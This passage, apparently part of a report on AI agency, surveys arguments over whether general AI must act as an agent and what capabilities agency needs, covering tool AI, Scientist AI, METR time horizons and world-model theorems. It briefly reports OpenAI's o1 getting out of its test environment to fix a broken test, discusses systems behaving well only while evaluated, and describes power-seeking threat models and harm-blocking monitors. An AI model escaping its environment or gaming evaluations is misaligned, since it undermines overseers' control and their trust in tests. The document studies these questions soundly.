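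The best choice depends on what someone wants to know. To find out which goal a system is pursuing on a particular job, it makes sense to look at the running instance and its harness, which contain the instructions and records. The model matters more for predicting what the system will do on other jobs. Stopping a run ends its pursuit of the current goal, but any tendency that came from training can appear again in the next run.

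## Does general intelligence bring agency with it?

An AI system can be narrow or broad, and it can act toward a goal or only give answers. Systems of all four kinds exist:

| | Only answers or predicts | Acts toward a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold | A chess program or a driverless taxi |
| **Broad** | A chatbot without tools | A coding agent |

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people don't usually count AlphaFold as an agent, because it only predicts. A driverless taxi can do little except drive, but it has to plan a route and avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. So a system doesn't need to be general to be an agent in the engineering sense, which is the sense used here unless stated otherwise. A system can also have very broad abilities without acting, as a chatbot does.

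However, the table doesn't show that this will still be possible for general AI. Nobody has shown that either of the broad systems matches people across most cognitive tasks, and more capable systems might at some point need to act as well as answer. The two systems may also run on the same model and differ only in the harness, so even if a general AI could exist without acting, people might add a harness that lets it act.

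### Showing a plan instead of carrying it out

In 2012, Karnofsky reviewed a charity that worked on the dangers of powerful AI. In the review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he complained that the charity took it for granted that AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

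Karnofsky described an AI program as working in two steps. It first calculates which action would score best on some measure, given its data. Then it either displays the result, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent. If programmers can write the first step separately, they can leave out the instruction to act. He suspected, without being very confident, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting on any. He concluded that people should expect AGI to work as a tool by default.

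Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool AI would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, explain to people what to collect and why. Others expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself. He replied that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, and the result would be a better tool. A third group thought that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied only that the remedy would be security measures against such people, thereby conceding that people might build agents even if tool AI is possible.

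A program that only displays plans can still do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity, preferred to call such systems "planning Oracles" in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. The name is a useful reminder that somebody will probably follow the plan. The essayist Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a tool's answers less as they grow to trust it, and that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback. Even Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on, because many drivers follow its directions.

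*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for reaching a goal will make good use of all the resources an AI's owner has, and that the AI itself is one of the most powerful. A tool that looked for the best plan might therefore recommend that its owner let it act. The tool doesn't have to want anything to recommend this, and the owner can decline, but an owner who cares about the goal has a reason to accept.

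Karnofsky's separation also works differently for language models. They have no hand-written scoring step that a programmer could cut off from the rest. A developer can instead remove the harness, and without it the model can't carry anything out. This preserves most of what Karnofsky wanted, but it doesn't give people the clear view of the system's reasoning that he expected from a tool.

### Many services instead of one agent

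In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether general intelligence has to belong to a single system. He proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform some task, such as translation or engineering design. Some of these systems would develop new services when a client needed something that no existing service could do. They would interpret the request, ask for clarification, build and test a system, and upgrade it after people had used it. The collection could eventually cover every task, even if no single system in it could. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" does in AGI, but without implying an agent.

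Translation is his main example of a service that could be extremely knowledgeable and still harmless. A translator of technical and literary texts would benefit from knowing psychology, history, geophysics and engineering, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. Training it harder for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on that task and give it no reason to acquire money or prevent people from switching it off.

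Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. Research consists of many tasks, such as searching for better designs and running tests, and AI can take them over one at a time. Better AI would then speed up the development of still better AI, but through a research process that people can inspect rather than inside an agent that rewrites itself. He also separates learning from use. For example, driverless cars can send their driving data to a central developer, who trains an improved system and installs it in every car, so no car has to learn by itself.

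Drexler's account of how general capability could exist without a general agent is convincing, but it is less successful as a forecast, since one language model now does translation, programming and legal drafting instead of a separate service for each. The account also moves the problem of boundaries to a larger scale, because a collection of services that can do everything on request could presumably also run a long project if somebody connected them in a loop. Drexler doesn't claim otherwise. He expects people to build agents as useful products, warns that the services could help somebody build a dangerous one, and says researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services.

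### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a single, very capable system with no goals, which they call Scientist AI. They say agency has three pillars: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning. An image classifier that only fits its data has no preference, but it would acquire one if its designers weighted one category twice as heavily as the others.

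Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one of these would avoid most of the risk of people losing control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would not be goal-directed and, as a precaution, would have almost no affordances, since it would only report probabilities.

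It has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories about what causes what, and weights each theory by how simple it is and how well it fits the observations:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the observations if the theory is true

As in Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight. Suppose two theories could explain the trial results of a new drug. Theory A takes 10 bits to state and theory B takes 12, so A starts with four times the weight of B. If the results are eight times as probable under B as under A, B ends with twice the weight of A, or two thirds of the total. The chance that the drug will seriously harm patients is 3% under A and 60% under B.

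The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. Here it would report (1/3 × 3%) + (2/3 × 60%) = 41%. A system that committed to the simpler theory would report 3% and might encourage people to go ahead. Real questions involve too many theories to average one by one, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the answer. Much of its training data would come from the world model, which can generate as many imaginary cases as the developers have the computing power for. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page, though playing it well takes a large neural network.

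Scientist AI also treats human writing differently from a language model. If an advertiser writes that a supplement cures colds, a language model learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would record only that somebody wrote the sentence, then model its possible causes, such as the supplement working or the advertiser wanting to sell it. It could then estimate the probability that the claim is true, without learning to imitate the people who make it.

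### How it is supposed to avoid having goals

A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who read its answers. If it had a goal, it could choose answers that promote that goal. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to remove that choice. Each question has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, and training rewards the system only for getting close to it. Training uses a fixed dataset, so the system can't improve its score by changing anything outside itself.

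A question that assumes something impossible has no single correct answer. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and if the assumption has a probability of zero, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Any answer would be equally correct, and the system's choice among them could have unintended effects, so users have to keep their questions consistent. Self-fulfilling predictions cause a similar problem. If a forecast that a candidate will win persuades people to vote for her, and a forecast that she will lose keeps them at home, either forecast could come true. Users can avoid this by asking how likely she would be to win if nobody saw the answer.

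The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan. Finally, the preference for simple theories should count against any theory that contains a hidden agenda. If the agenda takes ten extra bits to describe, the theory starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would have without the agenda.

The argument about hidden agendas is the weakest of these. It applies to the exact weights, but the system would use a neural network that only approximates them, and nobody has shown that the easiest network to train is free of agendas. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the approximation more accurate, and agree that the threat needs more research. They also say that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on small theories in particular fields. With Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues have therefore argued that a highly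 intelligent system without goals is possible, but they have not yet demonstrated it.

The more modest short-term plan for Scientist AI is to adapt an existing leading model to estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high. This would be useful, but it would make the first version of Scientist AI part of a system that acts.

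### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern argues that tools will always tend to be less intelligent than agents, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a program has to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 by testing whether numbers are above or below it. If the program always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves the range, and ten tests locate the cut-off to within about a thousandth. If it has to test numbers picked at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests for the same precision.

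Gwern finds that agency gives AI systems an advantage at many levels. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns more from another cat than from another dog, so it should be able to request another cat. A system can also choose which part of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard problem and how to adjust its own training. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, but it became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions missing from the human games. Chai and Railton likewise call agency a core element of how AI systems become more intelligent, because every action tests the system's expectations.

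Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more, since the agent can decline to act. He acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful. Even then, the proof shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and the difference could be small.

The larger difficulty is that Gwern uses "action" for very different things. A translation program selects when it gives more attention to one word than another, but this doesn't bring it closer to pursuing a goal in the world. Most of his examples are like this, and they are good evidence that systems benefit from controlling their own computation. But a system like Scientist AI could also do this.

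A system that learns by acting also doesn't have to be used as an agent. A program that learned Go by playing millions of games can display the move it rates highest and let a person decide. Bengio and colleagues propose that people ask an AI which experiment is likely to reduce uncertainty the most, and then run it themselves. And language models acquired most of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text that they did not choose. Gwern's argument is strongest for skills that no existing data contains. A collection of random robot-arm movements would include hardly any successful grips, so a system could learn very little about gripping from it. The system would have to try grips, see what happened and try again.

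### Why users want agents

Gwern's simpler, economic argument is that people who ask an AI for advice want something done, and an agent can do it for them. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the work, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time. If AI then cuts the nine hours to six minutes, the review takes up 91% of the remaining time, and skipping it would make the job eleven times faster.

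The person reviewing an AI's choices may also stop improving them. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Drexler objects more specifically that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company may want software to route its deliveries without asking anyone, but it has much less reason to let the software decide which business to be in. He adds that people can guide and monitor a fast process without approving each step. The economic pressure to delegate is therefore strongest for steps that are frequent,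 fast and easy to check. It favours systems that pursue goals people set, with little supervision, much more than systems with goals of their own.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor can become an agent without learning anything new. If a language model's input describes someone who wants the cheapest train to Leeds and has just opened a timetable, a likely continuation is the sensible next step. A harness can then carry out that step and prompt the model for the next one. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility for language models trained only for prediction. In terms of their three pillars, the model supplies the intelligence, the written instructions supply the goal, and the harness supplies the affordances and a record of what has happened.

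Even Scientist AI, a system carefully designed to lack agency, depends on controlling what people connect it to. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and report back what happened. They propose using a second copy to estimate the harm an answer could do and withhold the answer if the risk is too great. They say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

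In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) objects to the idea that a model, memory and tools add up to an agent. He thinks agency depends on how the parts work together over time, including whether the system can judge that something needs doing. He imagines an assistant that receives a critical warning from work, several family messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. It may understand all three and still interrupt at the wrong moment or mention the least important first. Ferreira says most current systems wait for a request, a schedule or some other outside event, and then carry out a long series of steps. His paper is purely theoretical, but this description fits coding agents well. By his own definition, a system that acts only when told can still be an agent, so his objection shows only that a looped predictor's agency is limited.

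A plain predictor in a loop is also unreliable. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the system can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete about 37% of such tasks. Developers who wanted useful agents therefore had good reason to train their models to act as well as connect them to tools.

### What developers did between 2024 and 2026

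Over these years, the makers of leading models increasingly applied reinforcement learning to tool use, rewarding whole sequences of searches, commands and file edits that completed a task. Models learned when to look something up and what to try after an error. Acting, which a harness had previously added to a finished model, became part of the model's training.

In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described leading companies as focused on building agents that could handle almost any human task. Chai and Railton cite a survey in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI said they were exploring or developing agents, though "exploring" can mean very little. By September 2026, Ferreira took it as given that agents call tools, revise their plans, evaluate their own progress and continue until they judge a task complete.

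Gwern's forecast of what people would build has therefore proved much more accurate than Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would work as a tool by default. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, gives the obvious explanation that agents make business sense and users want them. It also makes the stronger claim that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends this. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is real evidence that a system may take steps nobody planned. However, o1 was attempting a task that people had given it, on a computer where it could run commands, so the incident is only weak evidence about whether a model that only answers questions would develop any drive to act.

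### Incentives and necessity

The industry's choice to build agents shows that developers expected them to be worth more than tools, but not that a general AI has to be an agent. To show that, somebody would have to put comparable money and talent into a system that doesn't act and find that it stopped improving at some point. Scientist AI, a proposal for such a system, was still a research plan when companies were already training agents at scale.

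It is also hard to tell how much of the recent improvement came from acting. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer to a mathematics problem, which a model can reach without affecting anything outside its own text. Better reasoning from this kind of training is not evidence for Gwern's view that systems have to act in the world to become more intelligent. A model that has learned to use tools can also still answer questions without them, so a developer can return it to the chatbot's place in the table by removing its tools.

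Whether a general AI must be able to act depends partly on how general AI is defined. A system can pass a test of knowledge and reasoning just by answering questions. Chollet's definition requires a system to learn new skills, and some skills can't be learned from existing data. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could work out the ARC-AGI-3 games only by making moves in them. Karnofsky would have the system suggest each move and a person make it. That would work for a drug trial, where each experiment takes months and deserves a committee's attention. In a game with hundreds of moves, the person would soon approve every suggestion without thinking, and would then only be carrying out the system's moves, as a harness does. For skills of this kind, there may be no real difference between an agent and a tool that learns equally well.

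A system that has to experiment still doesn't need goals of its own, because people can decide what it should try to find out. Chai and Railton observe that agents in nature revise their final goals as well as their plans, and that an agent with more fixed responses adapts less well to changing circumstances. Developers might one day let an AI agent revise its final goals for that reason, but they would again be choosing to do so because it is useful, and an AI could be general without it.

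## What must an AI system be able to do before it can act as an agent?

Deep Blue was an agent in the engineering sense although it could do very little. A system that acted competently in the wider world for weeks at a time would need many more abilities, and researchers have proposed several lists of them.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested six traits of agency in 2020. A system with self-awareness understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Planning means considering many courses of action, including long ones, and consequentialism means choosing among them by their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time. A coherent system works as a whole to carry out a single plan, and a flexible one changes the plan when circumstances change. Ngo treats each trait as a spectrum. A calculator probably has none of them,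 while a satnav has a little consequentialism because it sends drivers around traffic. He argues that developers would have to train a system in ways that encourage these traits, because intelligence alone would not produce them.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a shorter list because he considers only systems that might take power from people. Such a system would have advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. It would also have agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Finally, it would have strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate picture of what it could gain by acquiring power over people and the world.

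*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the ways researchers test agents and groups these methods under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence is the ability to stay logically consistent in memory, context and intent over time.

The lists overlap a good deal once one allows for their different purposes:

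| Capability | Ngo | Carlsmith | Lassiter and Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and acting | Assumed | Assumed | Environmental interaction |
| A model of the world | Assumed by planning | Part of agentic planning | Environmental interaction |
| Planning and judgement | Planning, consequentialism, scale | Agentic planning | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Reliability on long tasks | Flexibility | Not listed | Learning and adaptation |
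| Memory and learning | Not listed | Learning during use not required | Learning and adaptation, temporal coherence |
| Awareness of its own situation | Self-awareness | Strategic awareness | No separate dimension |
| Goals that persist | Coherence | Constant goals not required | Temporal coherence |
| Goals nobody assigned | Not listed | Not required | Part of autonomy and goal-directed behaviour |

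The merged list omits advanced capability because an agent doesn't have to be better than people at anything. A mouse, for example, is an agent. Carlsmith needs this condition only because he is asking which agents would be dangerous.

### Perceiving and acting

An agent must be able to observe and change its surroundings. For a coding agent, the harness supplies the tools to do this, but the model still has to request the right tool with the right details. Lassiter and Bent describe the Tool Dexterity Index, a score that gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for overlooking a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. If an agent has ten opportunities, makes the best choice seven times, misuses a tool once and overlooks a better one twice, it scores (7 − 1 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

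A good agent also has to cope with small changes in its surroundings. For example, if somebody swapped the first-name and surname columns in a table of graduates, a robust agent reading the names aloud would still say them in the right order. The leading systems of 2026 still fail at some computer tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's scores showed, but they can perceive and act in software environments.

### A model of the world

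To choose an action for its effects, an agent needs a way to predict them. Researchers call this a world model, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they also use the term for video generators and simulators. A useful world model doesn't have to cover everything. A parcel delivery robot's model needs to include which doors open, but it can leave out the colour of the walls.

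Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world, at least in a simplified setting. Their result conflicts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model because an agent can keep looking at the world and reacting to it.

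This definition of a competent agent assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals, such as reaching the workshop and then returning to the door. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A competent agent must achieve every goal up to a certain depth at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

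The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip, so the command "forward" doesn't always work. An observer asks the robot either to turn left and then have at most 50 of the next 100 forward commands work, or to turn right and then have more than 50 work. The robot can't control the slipping, so it does best by choosing the more likely option. If the command works 70% of the time, it turns right. The observer then raises the threshold to 51, 52 and so on, until the robot switches to turning left at about 70. The observer can conclude from this that the command works about 70% of the time.

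By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can reconstruct the rules of the environment from the agent's choices. The choices must therefore contain that information, even if nobody can find anything resembling a map inside the agent. For a transition with probability p, the error in the reconstruction is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. If the agent can handle goals with 10,001 sub-goals, the margin falls to 0.7 points. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, would have to contain a model accurate to about 2 points if it could maintain that success rate on goals this deep.

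Agents whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after their first action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform its task perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. A world model becomes necessary when goals have several steps.

They also tested a version of the method on agents that did not meet all the assumptions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the rules with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require an agent to be competent at every goal, though the test environment was very small.

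The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. The result for partly random agents requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate reconstruction. That result matters for language models, which usually select their output partly at random. However, the environment still has to be finite and have fixed rules, and nobody has shown that a language model is competent at the range of goals the theorem requires. The theorem therefore doesn't show that today's agents understand the world well.

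Direct tests suggest that language models understand unevenly how the world works. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on running a simulated world, which required them to turn the events of a story into correct changes to the world and carry their consequences forward. Scores fell steadily as ready-made structure was removed from the world, and every model was worst at checking causes and effects. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of earlier tests, reports that models from 2024 were unreliable at predicting the next state of a text game, especially when something changed without the player doing it. The newer test is the better guide to models in late 2026, and it still found them weak at causal reasoning, which is what an agent most needs from a world model.

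This may be partly because developers have trained models mainly to act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) says that research on language agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions and neglected predicting their results. It introduces a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including websites, phones and the command line. An agent could use such a simulator to try out a plan before acting, although it would inherit the simulator's mistakes.

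### Planning and judgement

Carlsmith says a system is planning, in the sense that agency requires, only if it uses its plans to select actions that promote its objectives. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify if it isn't using the plan this way. AlphaGo does, since it considers future positions in order to win. Carlsmith doesn't require the objectives to be mathematically explicit, and he allows that a system may have none when nobody has given it a task.

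Some planning failures are fairly easy to detect. Lassiter and Bent describe a "loop rate", which is the share of an agent's actions that repeat earlier ones. An agent that uses only 5 different actions in 20 steps has a loop rate of 75% and is probably stuck. Good planning is harder to measure. Another score compares each of the agent's steps with the step at the same position in a reference plan. An agent that added one sensible step at the beginning and then followed the plan exactly could score zero, because every later step would be in the wrong position.

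Coding agents can make plans, carry them out and revise them after errors. They are much weaker when nobody can easily check the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's employees considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

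The result for the evaluations is hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the same employees would have found useful. But both results fit the way developers train these models. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

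### Long tasks and reliability

An agent that can plan may still fail before it finishes. METR uses time horizons to measure how long a task AI systems can complete. It pays people with relevant skills to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimates from the successful attempts how long each task takes a person. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as going from 1 hour to 2. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured in human working time, so a system with a five-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes to finish a five-hour task. It might also fail at that task.

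The curve METR fits has a simple form. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the odds of success are:

(h ÷ t)^b

The number b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR originally estimated h at 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes). Aigazine gives the estimate's margin of error as just under 2 hours to over 20 hours. METR put the model's 80% horizon at only 27 minutes.

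This gap is surprisingly large. Suppose the model had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work. Its chance of completing a task would then halve with every additional 289 minutes:

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ 289)

The chance would be 80% when t = 289 × log(0.8) ÷ log(0.5), which is 93 minutes. METR's figure is less than a third of this. The two published horizons imply that b is about 0.58, so each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5:

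| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 1,156 minutes (about 19 hours) | 6% | 31% |

Compared with a system that fails at a constant rate, the model on this curve is less reliable at short tasks and more reliable at very long ones. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If one fifth of all tasks, short or long, required something the model could not do at all, it could never succeed at more than 80% of short tasks, and its 80% horizon would be practically zero however long its 50% horizon was. The model would have to gain the missing abilities to fix this, because making fewer random slips would not be enough.

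The shape of the curve may also be partly responsible. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 27 minutes is not a direct measurement of how the model did on 27-minute tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also makes a 27-minute horizon hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in success rates would change it a lot.

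More recent models have much longer horizons. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an 80% horizon of about an hour. It later lowered the 14.5-hour estimate to about 12 hours. In May, it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. METR doesn't measure every model, and may publish results some time after a model's release.

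METR had too few hard tasks. Most of the original ones had taken people 8 hours or less, and even after METR expanded the set in January, it said the latest models failed at relatively few. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the November update, but reported that measuring these abilities was becoming more difficult.

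The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time, which METR has put at about four months, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, a bias that could also affect the doubling time.

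A good result on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart would predict. This evidence is important because it comes from people's real work, but it is also biased, since people may give an AI harder and messier jobs as they come to trust it. Still, anyone who uses an agent for real work will give it messy jobs too, so Naam's figures are probably the better guide to how long an agent can be left alone.

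### Memory and learning

People who work on a long project remember what they have done and get better at it. Language models do neither by themselves because their weights normally stay fixed during use. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

Long inputs and saved notes can partly make up for this, and Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. These methods may be enough for a task that lasts hours.

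Notes become less adequate as a project gets longer, because an agent has to decide what to write down before it is clear what will matter, and later has to recognise when an old note is relevant. Some knowledge is also hard to put into notes. A person who has edited a hundred articles will notice a weak argument more quickly, but probably couldn't write instructions that would give a beginner the same skill. An agent can record that a client prefers short reports, but that note gives it an extra instruction without making it a more skilled writer.

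Researchers can measure whether an agent still uses earlier information correctly. Lassiter and Bent give a formula, from work by Meshkov, for how this ability declines with d, the number of steps since the agent obtained the information:

C(d) = α × e^(−βd) + (1 − α) ÷ (1 + γd²)

The first part describes rapid forgetting and the second describes slower forgetting, while α determines how much each counts. With the invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the score falls from about 80% after one step to 25% after ten. Researchers would have to estimate the real values for each agent. Meshkov also proposes that an agent should use earlier information correctly at least 95% of the time on tasks of two or three steps and 70% of the time on tasks of eight or more. Eight steps is very short for systems that now work for hours. Lassiter and Bent say researchers still need to develop good tests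 of agents' memory.

Developers can train the next version of a model on records of how people used the last one, so AI systems learn from experience between releases. But an agent already in use doesn't benefit until somebody replaces its model. This seriously limits a system that is supposed to manage something for years, but it is less clearly a limit on agency. People with severe amnesia can still form intentions and act on them, and Carlsmith explicitly doesn't require an agent to learn during use.

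### Awareness of its own situation

An agent can't plan well without understanding its own place in the world, however much else it knows. It might promise work it can't do, or undo its own earlier changes because it thinks someone else made them. Ngo notes that a system trained on abstract, third-person information could have a sophisticated model of the world that doesn't include itself.

Self-awareness in this sense is unrelated to consciousness and includes knowing what one can do. Researchers can test this by asking an agent how confident it is before each task. If it says 90% for ten tasks and completes six, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. It also couldn't tell in advance which tasks it would complete, because it gave them all the same number. The Brier score, which Lassiter and Bent include in their survey, measures both problems together by taking the average squared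 difference between the stated confidence and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. In the version they use, which subtracts this average from 1, the agent scores 1 − (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.67. It would have scored 0.76 if it had said 60% every time.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) rates current agents' models of themselves as "fragmentary", because they are mostly limited to confidence about a single step. An agent may be able to estimate how likely a command is to work without knowing whether it can finish the project. This is consistent with Mollick's experience with Claude Fable, which could fix weaknesses in its work but did not notice them.

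A second part is knowing one's circumstances. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Language models routinely say they are AI systems, but this is weak evidence that they know it, because developers train them to say so. A better test is whether a system behaves differently when it has reason to think people are evaluating it. This ability would also make other tests less trustworthy, since a system that recognised a test could behave well only until it ended.

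Strategic awareness, the last part, requires more than general knowledge. A chatbot can explain why money and computing power help people achieve their aims, but to meet Carlsmith's condition, a system would have to use this understanding in its own plans. Current systems have the knowledge, though it is much less clear how often they use it. Lassiter and Bent recommend building better tests of whether agents keep track of their own state, so any verdict has to be tentative.

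### Goals that persist

An agent can't finish a long task if it forgets the goal or gives up at the first obstacle. But keeping a goal until the end of a task is very different from having the same goal in every task.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) divides agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, such as always favouring a certain kind of solution whether or not the task calls for it. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking people. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by trying other approaches when the first one fails. A good coding agent scores high on independent operation and goal persistence while it works, but its preference rigidity should be lower because users want it to adopt their preferences.

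Boddy and Joseph argue that most tests of agents don't separate agency from intelligence. An agent might complete more tasks because it is more capable or because it tries harder. They propose recording the model's internal numbers in situations that call for more or less persistence, and finding the direction in which the numbers differ. Shifting the numbers slightly either way along that direction should then make the agent more or less persistent. People could adjust each dimension of agency, such as persistence, with a slider, and a regulator could set a limit for agents that work on power grids, for example.

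This would be very useful if it worked, but so far no experiments support it. It also assumes that the dimensions are independent of intelligence. An agent that doesn't try another approach may lack persistence, or it may not have thought of one. Turning persistence down far enough to make an agent safe could also stop it from finishing ordinary work.

The evidence about persistence in current systems is mixed. Agents now finish tasks that would take a person many hours, so they must be able to keep a goal for that long. But Boddy and Joseph cite a 2025 study in which agents running a simulated vending machine behaved inconsistently over long periods, though the models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026. The same agent may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and as Perrier and Bennett argue, slightly different wording can change what it does.

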